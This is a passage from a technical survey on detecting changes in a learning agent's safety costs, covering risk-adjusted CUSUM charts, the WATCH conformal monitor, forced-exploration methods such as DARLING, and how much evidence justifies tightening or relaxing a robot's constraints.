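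*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* (Tan, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extends risk adjustment from yes-or-no outcomes to counts, predicting daily flu cases from factors such as the weather. In simulations, the charts were meant to average 400 observations before a false alarm. The unadjusted charts averaged between about 267 and 443, depending on the conditions, while the adjusted ones stayed close to 400. The unadjusted charts detected real changes slightly faster, but their alarms were less credible. A similar chart could monitor a safety cost that counts collisions per trip.

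Adjustment doesn't make the false alarm rate constant. Wittenberg used records of 2,218 operations, in which the predicted risk of death ranges from 2.5% for a patient with a risk score of 0 to about 20% for a score of 30. One chart averaged 7,500 operations before a false alarm for the original patients, 4,342 for a much sicker group and 12,434 for a much healthier one. Similarly, if the robot's chart averages 10,000 crossings before a false alarm on the old routes, it averages about 6,800 when 90% of crossings are wet. The robot falls about 250 times per false alarm in both conditions, so an operator who wants a fixed rate could set it per fall.

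In one of Wittenberg's simulated runs, the patients become sicker after patient 200 while the surgeon performs as well as before, and the adjusted chart signals a deterioration at patient 349. The mean time to a false alarm is 4,342 patients, so an alarm that soon after the change would occur in only about one run in thirty. In another run, the odds of death double while the patients become healthier, and the chart gives no signal. Wittenberg recommends either continually adjusting the threshold to keep the false alarm rate constant or monitoring the patient mix alongside the outcomes. For an agent, the patient mix corresponds to the visitation distribution, which the agent can record without waiting for falls.

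These results are more relevant to safety costs than results for generic signals, since a death after surgery is a harmful event with a hazard. But which patients arrive doesn't depend on a policy that learns from earlier deaths. The score remains valid for a learning agent because it conditions on state and action, but the mean time to a false alarm will vary as the agent changes its routes.

### Adapting to new inputs with WATCH

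The risk-adjusted chart needs a hazard model that gives correct probabilities. WATCH, a monitoring method from Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), needs only a score for how unusual each outcome is. They designed it for AI systems that predict a label Y from an input X, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records. It is meant to adapt to mild changes in the mix of inputs and to raise an alarm when the labels change for the same inputs. For a safe agent, X would be the state and action, and Y would be the cost.

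The method starts from a calibration set of n earlier observations. Each has a score v, for instance the distance between the prediction and the outcome. A new observation gets a conformal p-value:

p = (number of scores above the new one + u × number equal to it) / (n + 1)

where the new observation counts as equal to itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, p is uniform between 0 and 1. Many small p-values suggest that something has changed.

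Suppose a robot's record contains 2,000 old crossings, half of them on wet floors, with 40 falls on wet floors and 10 on dry ones. The score is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. A new fall gets a random p-value between 0 and about 0.025, and a safe crossing gets a larger one. If the robot starts making 90% of its crossings on wet floors, it falls on 3.7% of crossings, so 3.7% of the p-values lie below 0.025. An ordinary conformal test will eventually raise an alarm.

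WATCH avoids this alarm by weighting the calibration points. Each point's weight is a density ratio, the frequency of its input now divided by its frequency before. A wet crossing gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a dry one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The old falls now have a total weight of 40 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 74 out of 2,000, or 3.7%. New falls get p-values between 0 and about 0.037, and the p-values as a whole are uniform again. If the wet-floor hazard rises while the routes stay the same, the weights stay at 1 and the excess of small p-values remains.

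WATCH turns p-values into an alarm by betting on them, much like the test martingale described earlier. A bet on small values multiplies the martingale's value by 1.5 − p, and a bet on large values multiplies it by 0.5 + p. In practice the density ratio is unknown, so a classifier estimates it by learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A second martingale uses only the inputs and starts the weighting when they appear to have changed. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that outcomes have changed for the same inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, WATCH attributes the harm to a shift in inputs too extreme for the weighting to correct.

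In an experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 observations without making the predictions less reliable. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one did not. On images, WATCH raised no alarm for light and moderate changes in brightness but did at the most severe level, when only 30% of the images were still clean.

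They also changed the relation between inputs and labels, and compared WATCH with methods that directly track how often the prediction intervals miss the label. The table gives the mean delay, measured in observations. The first two columns show results when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, and the last two show results when one false alarm is allowed per 20,000 observations on average.

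| Data | WATCH | Tracking misses | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Tracking misses, change-point version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the stricter guarantee, WATCH is more than three times as fast on every dataset. With the looser guarantee, the advantage is much smaller and disappears for bike sharing. The ordinary martingale has almost the same delays as WATCH, so the weighting slows WATCH only slightly.

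A change in the rate of rare falls would be harder to detect than these changes. Almost every crossing is safe and gets a nearly random p-value, so most bets are on noise. When the fall rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, even the best bet that changes linearly with p yields about 0.0002 units of evidence per crossing, compared with 0.0026 for the likelihood ratio. A version for hazards would need a bet that gains mainly from very small p-values.

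### What an agent's data would require

The main theorem in the first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted an assumption needed for the weighted p-values to be independent. It stated that correct weights were enough, but Prinster and colleagues later found that this is false in general and gave a counterexample with three binary observations. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the second helps predict the third. Whenever the second is below one half, a bet on the third gains 8.3% on average even though the null hypothesis is true, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

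The corrected theorem assumes "bag sufficiency", which means that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The experiments are unaffected because their observations are independent under the null hypothesis. The guarantee is also limited because the calibration set stays fixed once the weighting starts, so all later p-values depend on the same data. It holds only if the designer draws a fresh calibration set each time or the set is large enough to represent the true distribution of scores.

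An agent's data generally violate bag sufficiency. The robot's next position depends on its current one, and its next action may depend on whether it has just fallen. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) provides a test for such data. The test makes many shuffled copies of the record. If all shuffles are equally likely to be drawn, it weights each copy by the probability that the agent's algorithm would have chosen the actions in that copy given the history in that copy. The p-value is the total weight of the copies, including the original, that show at least as much evidence of a change as the original. It is valid for any sample size and any decision rule, provided that the analyst knows the rule and outcomes depend only on the current state and action.

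To test for a change in the cost function, one could shuffle only the falls among crossings with the same state and action, leaving the states and actions in place. Changes in the dynamics would then not affect the test. All shuffled copies of the data get equal weight if the robot ignores falls when it chooses routes. If it reacts to falls, copies in which its actual choices would have been unlikely get less weight. Given the current state and action, a fall must also have no effect on the next state, so a fall that ends the trip would need separate treatment.

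Three obstacles remain. Nair and Janson's test takes a record of fixed length, whereas a monitor must be able to signal at any time. The designer must also store the probability of every action, which is easy for a simple policy but harder when the policy keeps learning. Finally, WATCH's diagnosis fails when routes and hazards change together. Both martingales may then signal, and the method would attribute the change to the inputs even though the hazard has risen. This matters more for a learning agent than for a fixed predictor, because the agent changes its own inputs as it learns. Prinster and colleagues list the monitoring of AI agents as future work.

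### Causes that the data cannot separate

Conditioning on state and action works only if the state includes everything that affects the hazard. Suppose 10% of wet floors are soapy, and the robot falls on 22% of soapy crossings and 2% of other wet ones. Its overall wet-floor hazard is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%. If the cleaners then use soap more often and the soapy share rises to 22%, the overall hazard becomes 0.22 × 22% + 0.78 × 2% = 6.4%. Only the dynamics have changed, since soapy floors and other wet floors are each as dangerous as before. But if the robot cannot sense soap and meets it at random, its data are the same as if the hazard of every wet floor had risen to 6.4%.

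The reason for the higher risk may not matter for the robot's next crossing, since wet floors are now riskier on average either way. It does matter if the robot's timing determines how much soap it encounters. If the robot starts following the cleaners down the corridor, it will record a higher hazard on wet floors. A designer who concludes that the cost function has changed will then restrict all wet floors, when a different schedule would have been enough.

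Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* that whether a process has the Markov property depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the agent's entire history, the property holds automatically. This doesn't help detect changes, because no history occurs twice and there is nothing to compare. Their model infers hidden states and keeps separate rules for transitions and rewards, but it can distinguish the causes of a change only if the observations contain some trace of the hidden variable.

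A wrong hazard model can also make other changes look like a changed cost. The unadjusted chart is an extreme example, equivalent to an adjusted chart whose model ignores the floor. Smaller errors matter too. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* shows in simulations that estimation error and a wrong baseline hazard shape can each move the probability of a false signal away from its intended value.

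The model's errors are most likely where the agent has little experience. Suppose the model predicts a 4% hazard for the wet loading bay, but the bay slopes and the true hazard has always been 10%. While the bay accounts for 1% of crossings, the adjusted chart with R = 2 falls by about 0.007 per crossing on average. Then the operator starts to reward speed, and the robot makes 40% of its crossings through the bay. The chart now rises by about 0.008 per crossing and soon signals a changed cost, although only the reward and the routes have changed.

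A separate chart for the bay would show where the problem is, but not whether the hazard there is new. If the robot made 1,000 crossings before the reward changed, about ten of them went through the bay. The chance of no falls in ten crossings is 66% at a hazard of 4% and 35% at 10%, so an early record with no falls would be weak evidence of which hazard the bay had at the time.

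## Why an avoided hazard may have to be probed

Ten crossings of the loading bay were too few to show what its hazard had been, and a safety constraint can reduce the number of crossings to zero. Suppose the operator bans every action with a hazard above 5%. The wet-floor hazard rises from 4% to 6.4%, a detector raises an alarm, and the robot stops crossing wet floors. A month later the cleaners return to the old polish and the hazard drops back to 4%. The robot now uses only dry routes and falls on 1% of its crossings, as it would if the wet floors were still slick, so it can run for years without collecting any evidence that the ban is out of date.

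A rise in danger is therefore easier to detect than a drop. If a floor in regular use becomes more dangerous, falls accumulate until a test detects the change, but the robot gets no new data from a banned floor that becomes safer. A ban that follows a false alarm also cuts off the data that would have exposed the mistake. Unless something else lifts bans, false alarms will eventually leave every floor banned.

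A limit on average cost slows a test for a drop but doesn't stop it completely, as a ban does. Under the 3% limit, the robot can still make 37% of its crossings on slick wet floors, so the test takes about 2.7 times as many crossings as it would if every crossing were wet.

### Dormant changes

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, give a formal definition of such a change. They call a change dormant under a policy π₀ if

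P_old(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = P_new(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

when the agent follows π₀. Each side is the probability of a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. The equality must hold for every trajectory, up to the time when the agent receives a new task.

If the agent never visits a state-action pair where the transition probabilities p have changed, no passive test can do better than guessing whether the change occurred. The probability of a trajectory is the product of π₀(a | s) for each action and p(s′ | s, a) for each transition, and the change affects none of these factors along the agent's trajectories. Any statistic computed from a trajectory therefore has the same distribution with or without the change. The divergence D is zero, and the delay |ln α|/D is infinite.

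Nguyen and Huynh study faults in actuators, such as the motors that move a robot's joints, not changes in costs. If a motor has lost most of its strength but the current task never uses it, the fault multiplies a command of zero and has no effect. The argument extends to costs if the likelihood of the observed data, a product over time steps, also includes the probability P(y | s, a) of the observed cost y at each step. If the agent never takes the banned action, a change in that action's hazard doesn't affect the likelihood, because none of the factors involve that action.

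Their remedy is to test the motors before the next task arrives. The agent has a library of test movements, each pulsing one motor for eight time steps. A learned model predicts how a healthy robot and a robot with a fault of known size would respond. The agent measures how far the real response departs from the healthy prediction in the direction of the faulty one. It sorts the result into one of five bins and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor has failed. It then chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of testing cost.

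A separate calculation estimates how much strength the motor has left, using only responses whose bin is evidence of a fault. After an alarm, the agent can make up to two more test movements. It then scales its commands to compensate for the fault and computes a lower bound on its performance on each possible task. If the bound is too low, the agent uses a fallback policy.

Nguyen and Huynh tried this on six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused motor dropped to 35% of its normal effect. They set the alarm threshold for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of faults detected:

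| Robot | Motors that could fail | Their method | Best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0 | 33.5 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5 | 32.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5 | 24.0 |

Detection gets worse as the number of possible faults grows, because the agent has to spread a few tests over more motors. On four of the robots, the detection rate rose from 20% with two tests after the fault to 69% with six. In one comparison, performance fell below the certified bound in about 15% of cases, although the bound was designed for an error rate of 10%.

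The need to spread tests over many candidates should carry over to hazards, but the detection rates would not. A single pulse measures a motor's response on a continuous scale, while a wet crossing gives only a yes-or-no result.

### When to stop earning and start testing

Even a harmless test takes time away from the agent's task. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, analyse this trade-off for an agent that knows the old and new models but not when the change will happen. The policy that earns the most reward may collect very little evidence per step, which makes the detection delay long. Another policy takes the most informative action in each state, the one with the largest divergence between the new and old distributions of the next state. Their rule combines the two policies, using a detection statistic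 S and two thresholds, B < A:

- While S is at most B, the agent follows the best policy for the old model.
- While S is between B and A, it takes the most informative action.
- Once S exceeds A, it switches to the best policy for the new model.

If B equals A, the agent never probes, and if B is zero, it probes all the time until the alarm.

Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock while the distribution of demand changes. The remaining stock reveals demand only up to the amount on the shelf, so larger orders are more informative. They compared a rule with one threshold to a rule with two, each tuned for the lowest cost. With room for 20 units and a penalty of 200 per lost sale, the average total cost was 5,678 with one threshold and 5,051 with two. An oracle that knew the time of the change had a cost of 4,229, so the second threshold closed 43% of the gap between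 the single-threshold rule and the oracle. With room for only 10 units, the most informative policy provides less extra evidence, and the second threshold cut the total cost by 6% instead of 11%.

This rule may fail for a dormant change, because probing starts only when S exceeds B. If S is a CUSUM statistic, each uninformative step adds ln 1 = 0, so S stays at zero and the agent never probes. The Shiryaev statistic can rise without informative observations because it includes a prior probability of change. If that probability is 1% per step, the probability that the change has already happened passes 50% after 69 uninformative steps. A 50% threshold would then trigger a probe, much like a scheduled inspection.

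The prior can also be dangerous. If a ban makes probing impossible, the same probability passes 95% after about 300 steps, and the agent would switch to the new model without observing the banned floor. A designer could let the prior trigger a probe but require crossings before relaxing the constraint.

### Forced exploration in bandits

Another option is to probe at a fixed rate, whatever the statistic's value. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states. An agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2018) gives each arm its own change detector. The agent observes a reward only from the arm it plays, and a good algorithm rarely plays arms that look poor, so most of the detectors get very little data.

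Their solution is to play a random arm with probability α and otherwise follow the usual algorithm, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Each arm then gets at least a share α/K of the plays. For T plays in total, they prove an upper bound on how often the agent plays an arm when it isn't the best:

(changes + false alarms) × relearning + changes × delay + αT/K + a constant

where relearning is the number of plays the agent needs to rule out the arm again. The term αT/K is the price of forced exploration. A smaller α reduces it but makes the delay longer.

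Suppose a robot has ten routes and α is 5%. It takes each route at least once in 200 trips on average, so a test that needs 500 crossings of a banned route could take 100,000 trips. The theory concerns rewards, but because it assumes yes-or-no outcomes, the detector could also monitor falls. The theory also assumes that every change is at least 3ε for a known ε, so covering a drop from 6.4% to 4% would require an ε of at most 0.8 percentage points. In the theory, αT/K counts plays that earn too little reward, but on a banned route each of those plays would violate the constraint.

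### DARLING

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses forced exploration in full MDPs. It can wrap any learning algorithm designed for a stationary environment. The agent acts for T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. The rewards or dynamics change abruptly N times, and the agent is not given N or the times of the changes.

The method monitors each combination of state, action and step number separately. For each combination, one stream records the rewards, and a yes-or-no stream for each possible next state records whether the environment moved there. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that makes 200 reward streams and 2,000 transition streams. In the experiments, every stream has its own GLR test, which estimates the unknown new mean.

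The data come from probing episodes. DARLING runs one every 1/α episodes, and the agent chooses all its actions in that episode uniformly at random. Only the tests use these data. The learner never trains on them, so its own guarantees still hold between restarts. The probing rate is

α = √(kSAH) / (2√T (ln T)²)

where k is one plus the number of restarts so far. If any test signals a change, DARLING resets the learner and erases the histories of all the tests at the end of the episode. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reset only the affected arm.

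The theory needs two main assumptions:

- **Reachability:** under random actions, the agent reaches every state at every step with at least some probability p_m > 0. A loading bay behind five junctions with four exits each may have a probability of only 1 in 1,024.
- **Separability:** changes are far enough apart for the tests to detect one and then collect enough new data before the next. Collecting n observations in a stream takes roughly An/(p_m α) episodes.

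Gerogiannis and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total expected reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for each episode. Under these assumptions, and with a good enough learner inside, DARLING's regret is at most of order

√(S A H³ N T)

up to logarithmic factors. The bound adds up the losses from learning, probing and late detection. It does not show p_m, although delays grow at least in proportion to 1/p_m, so it is informative only if random actions reach every state reasonably often.

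They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order. The proof uses a tree of states in which one action, at one place and one step, gives a slightly better chance of a reward. It compares pairs of environments that differ in a single period between changes. The best action in the first environment is where the algorithm would look least often in the second. If the algorithm looks there often enough to do well in the first environment, it loses reward in the second. The difficulty is much the same as with a dormant change, except that the algorithm visits the changed place rarely instead of never.

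The experiments used ten simulated environments and 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned more reward than every competitor in all the settings with abrupt changes and also did well under gradual drift. Most of the experiments violated the theory's assumptions, which suggests the method is robust.

However, cumulative reward is only indirect evidence about detection. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that they set the probing rate by the formula. For the example with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it gives one probing episode in about 3,700, or 14 in the whole run. Each reward stream would get less than one observation on average, which is far too few to detect a change. The same is true whenever an episode has fewer steps than there are state-action pairs. Either the experiments probed more often than the formula implies, or much of DARLING's advantage came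 from the learner inside it.

### The criticism of MASTER

MASTER, an algorithm that Wei and Luo published in 2021, had the best earlier guarantee for an agent that doesn't know how often changes occur. It checks whether the learner is collecting less reward than its guarantees for a stationary environment allow, and has no separate tests for rewards and transitions. Those guarantees are loose, so only an enormous shortfall can trigger the detector. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in an MDP with finitely many states, the detector can't fire until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes have passed, which would take over 400 million years at a thousand episodes per second. In their own simplest test settings, it needs at least 7.7 × 10²⁰ episodes.

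They also report an error in MASTER's proof. MASTER runs several copies of its learner and randomly draws each copy's schedule at the start of each block of episodes. A key lemma uses the probability that a copy starts at a particular time, given that the block is still running. But a block ends early if a test fires, and whether a test fires depends on which copies have run. Knowing that the block is still running therefore changes the probabilities of the earlier draws, but the proof uses the original values.

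Gerogiannis and colleagues write in the main text that, to their knowledge, nobody can fix this error, but in the appendix they only doubt that there is an easy fix. They have a rival algorithm to promote, but a mathematician can check the argument without trusting them. Separately, the calculated figure of 10¹⁹ episodes would make the detector useless in practice even if someone repaired the proof.

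### Random probes under a safety constraint

DARLING does not monitor costs, but adding the cost streams suggested earlier would be easy and would mean 200 more streams in the example above. The restart rule is less suitable because, if the operator changed the reward for speed, a restart would also erase the record of falls, and a learner that starts from scratch tends to try unfamiliar actions. Resetting only the affected stream, as the bandit algorithm does, would avoid this.

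The random probes are a bigger problem. Suppose a trip passes ten junctions, and at each one two of the four exits lead across a banned wet floor with a hazard of 6.4%. The other two lead across dry floors. A random trip has an average of five banned crossings and 0.37 falls, compared with 0.10 falls for a trip on dry floors only. If the probes choose only among permitted actions, the average returns to 0.10 falls, but the tests on the banned floors get no data.

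Whether such probes are acceptable depends on how the operator has written the constraint. If it limits the average fall rate to 3%, the robot could make every twentieth trip a random one and still fall on about 1.1% of trips overall. If it bans individual actions, any probe needs an exception. An average limit also treats all failures alike, which may be reasonable for a robot that drops a parcel but not for a treatment that could kill a patient.

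Uniformly random actions are an inefficient way to review a ban. DARLING probes everywhere because it has no information about where a change might occur, but an operator reviewing a ban knows which action to test. The robot could make one planned wet crossing at a quiet time, at no more risk than any other wet crossing. The operator would still need many such crossings to justify relaxing the constraint, and if the hazard had not changed, the robot would fall an average of 6.4 times per 100 crossings.

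### Evidence without a forbidden action

Outside sensors can provide evidence without exposing the robot to the hazard. For example, a friction meter on a cleaning cart could measure every wet corridor daily. Each crossing would give a continuous reading, which is far more informative than the absence of a fall. But the meter measures friction rather than the hazard itself, so the operator needs a model that links the two. That model comes from old crossings, when the robot's tyres may have been newer.

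A simulator can estimate how often the robot would fall at a given friction, but it provides no new information about the actual floor. It is more useful for choosing which real test to run. Nguyen and Huynh cite ASID, a method that uses a simulator to design real-world movements that reveal physical properties such as mass or friction.

Data from other agents are direct evidence if those agents still use the banned floor. If every robot in a fleet obeys the ban, the fleet's data have the same gap as a single robot's. The operator could exempt one robot, but this only shifts the risk to that robot, because the fleet needs about as many wet crossings as a single robot would. If the exempt robot has better tyres than the rest, its record will also make the floor look safer than it is for the others.

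Human reports are most useful when people cause the change. A cleaner who says the old polish is back provides information that might otherwise take hundreds of crossings to collect. The report could raise the prior probability of a change in a Shiryaev test and trigger a planned probe. Incident reports are much weaker evidence of a drop in the hazard. People report falls but rarely safe crossings, and a month without reports may only mean that everyone avoided the corridor.

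Finally, the robot can probe at the edge of the permitted region. DARLING's version for linear MDPs shows when this can work. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, so a change anywhere shows up in at least one of any d state-action pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent. DARLING therefore only has to probe d such pairs per step. If a hazard were also linear in known features, and the permitted actions included enough independent pairs, the robot could detect a change in a banned action's hazard without ever taking that action.

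Suppose the hazard rises in a straight line with moisture, from 1% on dry floors to 3.7% on damp ones and 6.4% on wet ones. The ban above 5% still permits damp floors. When the old polish returns, the hazard drops to 2.5% on damp floors and 4% on wet ones, so damp crossings reveal both changes. But a damp crossing gives only about 0.41 times as much evidence as a wet one (0.0023 against 0.0055), so the robot needs 2.4 times as many. Collecting the same evidence on damp floors would therefore lead to 40% to 50% more falls than on wet ones. However, damp crossings don't break the rule, and the robot may be making many of them anyway.

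The method also depends heavily on the straight line. If the polish affects the hazard only when water stands on the floor, the hazard on a damp floor stays the same and the change remains dormant.

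## Setting the burden of proof for tightening and relaxing

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to change the robot's constraint, however the robot gets that evidence. Tightening and relaxing the constraint require different amounts because the possible mistakes affect different people and some can't be undone.

### The four errors

| Error | What happens | Who bears the loss | Can anyone undo it? |
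|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening without need | The robot avoids floors that are as safe as before | The operator and its customers | Yes, but a ban cuts off the data that would expose the mistake |
| Failing to tighten | The robot keeps falling at the higher rate | People near the robot, and the operator | The constraint, yes; an injury, often not |
| Relaxing wrongly | The robot returns to a floor that is still dangerous | People near the robot, and the operator | The same, though new falls soon expose the mistake |
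| Failing to relax | The robot keeps avoiding a floor that is safe again | The operator and its customers | Yes, at any time, but late deliveries stay late |

Caution can also cause harm. If an agent that doses a drug lowers its maximum dose without need, it undertreats the same patient whom an overdose would have harmed.

### From losses to a threshold

Suppose the operator has to decide once, with the evidence to hand. Let q be the probability that the hazard has risen, L_false the loss from tightening when it has not, and L_miss the loss from doing nothing when it has. Tightening has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L_false, and doing nothing has one of q × L_miss. Tightening is therefore better when

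q > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a missed rise is 50 times as bad as needless caution, a ban is warranted once q, the probability that the hazard is present, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The same threshold applies to lifting the ban, so the operator needs to be about 98% sure that the hazard has gone.

Because tightening and relaxing share one threshold, a single observation can reverse the decision. Suppose a dry floor has a hazard of either 1% or 2%, and q starts at 1%. One fall doubles the odds and puts q just above the threshold, and a single safe crossing then puts it just below again. Each revision of the constraint also incurs a loss, and including that loss separates the two thresholds. If it is half of L_false, the operator should tighten when q is above 2.9% and relax when q is below 1.0%.

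The losses also depend on how long an error lasts. Suppose the daily loss is 1 unit from needless caution and 50 units from a missed rise. If someone would notice a missed rise after 10 days, but a needless ban would produce no data and last 500 days, the total loss from either error is 500 units and the threshold is 50%. The 2% figure is right only if both errors last equally long.

### When it pays to wait

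The operator can also delay the decision and collect more data. If q is 3%, tightening now has an expected loss of 0.97 L_false, and never tightening has one of 1.5 L_false. The operator could instead let the robot make another 100 dry crossings. If it doesn't fall, q drops to 1.1% and the constraint stays as it is. If it falls one or more times, q is above 2% and the operator tightens. This plan tightens unnecessarily in 63% of cases where the hazard is unchanged and misses 13% of real rises, so its expected loss is 0.97 × 0.63 + 1.5 × 0.13 = 0.81 L_false.

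But the robot may do harm during the wait. If the losses build up evenly over the next 5,000 crossings, the wait takes up 2% of that period and the total is 0.83, which is still better than tightening now. If they build up evenly over only 200 crossings, half the harm happens during the wait, the total is 1.16, and the operator should tighten at once. Shiryaev's rule, described earlier, solves this kind of problem for a change that could come at any step.

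Under a ban, waiting has value only if the operator pays for probes or has another source of evidence, such as a friction meter.

### Which hypothesis stands until disproved

An operator without a credible value for q may prefer a significance test. Such a test needs a null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough:

- To tighten, disprove that the hazard is at or below the limit.
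- To relax, disprove that the hazard is at or above the limit.

Ten crossings without a fall are too few to disprove either the claim that the floor is safe or the claim that it is unsafe. A robot that was already using the floor will keep using it, and one that was banned from it will stay off. With so little evidence, the choice of null hypothesis determines whether the robot uses the floor.

Regulators face the same choice with land that may be radioactive. US surveyors usually assume that contamination exceeds the release criteria, so the owner must prove that the site is clean. In a review of the manual for these surveys, the EPA Science Advisory Board (2025) supported including a second scenario, which assumes that a site meets the criteria until proven otherwise. Who should have to supply the proof is a matter of policy, so the data can't settle which assumption is right.

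By convention, a test also limits only one of the two error rates, usually to 5%. For tightening, that is the rate of false alarms, which are less harmful than misses. If the robot makes 300 dry crossings and the operator tightens after seven or more falls, the false alarm rate is 3% at the old hazard of 1%, but the test misses 61% of rises to 2%. With q at 3% and the 50-to-1 ratio, its expected loss is 0.94, hardly better than tightening without any data (0.97). Tightening after four or more falls raises the false alarm rate to 35% but cuts the miss rate to 15%, and the expected loss drops to 0.56.

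For relaxing, a limit on false rejections does protect against the worse error, but the proof is expensive. Suppose the operator will lift a ban only after showing, with 95% confidence, that the hazard is below 0.1%. If the hazard were exactly 0.1%, the chance of n exposures without an incident would be 0.999ⁿ. This has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The operator therefore needs about 3,000 exposures without an incident. A floor with half the permitted hazard would pass this test 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. At 95% confidence, the operator would wrongly lift at most 5% of bans on floors whose hazard is at or above the limit. The probability that a particular floor is safe also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

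An operator who restarts the test after each failed attempt undermines the guarantee. At a hazard of exactly 0.1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 14 attempts passes is 51%. The betting test described earlier avoids this problem. The operator starts with 1 unit, multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999 after each safe exposure and by 0.2 after each incident, and lifts the ban when the total reaches 20. If the hazard is 0.1% or more, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Lifting the ban takes about 3,740 exposures if there are no incidents, plus about 2,010 for each incident.

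Showing that a hazard is just under the limit is harder still. The earlier ban covered floors with a hazard above 5%, and the old polish brings wet floors back to 4%. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 5%, the robot needs about 2,700 wet crossings and would fall about 110 times. If the operator only wants to rule out that the hazard is still 6.4%, about 560 crossings and 22 falls are enough. But with that easier test, the operator would also lift many bans on floors where the hazard had dropped only to 5.5%, still above the limit.

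### Testing risk against a tolerance

A null hypothesis can also leave room for changes too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this for prediction models, such as image classifiers. Their null hypothesis is

current risk ≤ original risk + tolerance

where risk is the expected loss per prediction, for example the error rate. From old data they compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk. From new data they compute a lower bound on the current risk, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

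The lower bound has to hold at all times at once. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a standard bound designed to fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data came in, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%. Their method therefore uses an anytime-valid bound.

When the distribution drifts, the test uses the running risk, which is the average risk over all the data since monitoring began. In one simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of ten points, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase in running risk. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, the only consistently harmful image distortion was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which a human reader would barely notice. On photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog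 consistently set off an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried ordinary conformal martingales, which look for any departure from the earlier data, on simulated changes in the class mix:

| Change | Effect on the classifier | Result for the conformal martingales |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, from 10% to 45% | Benign | Much the same as for the slow harmful drift |
| Slow, from 50% to 85% | Harmful | No consistent detection |
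| Sharp steps, from 10% to 90% | Harmful | Consistent detection |

The martingales missed a harmful change if it was already in place when monitoring began, because the new data all looked alike. Prinster and colleagues object that risk tracking tends to detect harm more slowly, and their results, given earlier, support this. The disagreement is partly about what the monitor should detect. A conformal martingale requires evidence that the data have changed, which can be quick to find, while a risk test requires evidence that the change is harmful enough.

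The running risk responds slowly to a change when an agent has a long record. If a robot falls on 1% of its first 10,000 dry crossings and on 2% after that, the running risk takes another 10,000 crossings to pass 1.5%. If the tolerance is half a percentage point, even a monitor that knew the true risk would not raise an alarm until after about 100 extra falls. Starting a new test at every step, as in Lorden's construction, removes this delay.

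These experiments test the method on prediction errors, but it works with any bounded loss, such as falls or a capped cost. However, its guarantee assumes independent observations, and a learning agent's observations aren't independent. A test for the wet-floor hazard should use only wet crossings. The operator can use the same bounds to relax restrictions, lifting a ban only when an upper bound on the hazard is below the limit.

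### When outcomes are scarce

Some costs are harder to observe than a robot's fall. Someone may have to watch video to count near misses, and the harm from a treatment may take months to appear. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces true errors with estimates. The method trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs, chooses a cut-off that separates high from low errors on old data, and monitors how often the predicted errors for new inputs exceed it. Its limit on false alarms holds only if, over time, the predicted errors for inputs with low true error exceed the cut-off no more often than they did in the old data.

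On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simple average detected 1%.

A more basic problem is that the second model, like the moisture sensor in the earlier example, can't detect a change in the safety cost function itself. It receives only the inputs, which for an agent are the state and action.

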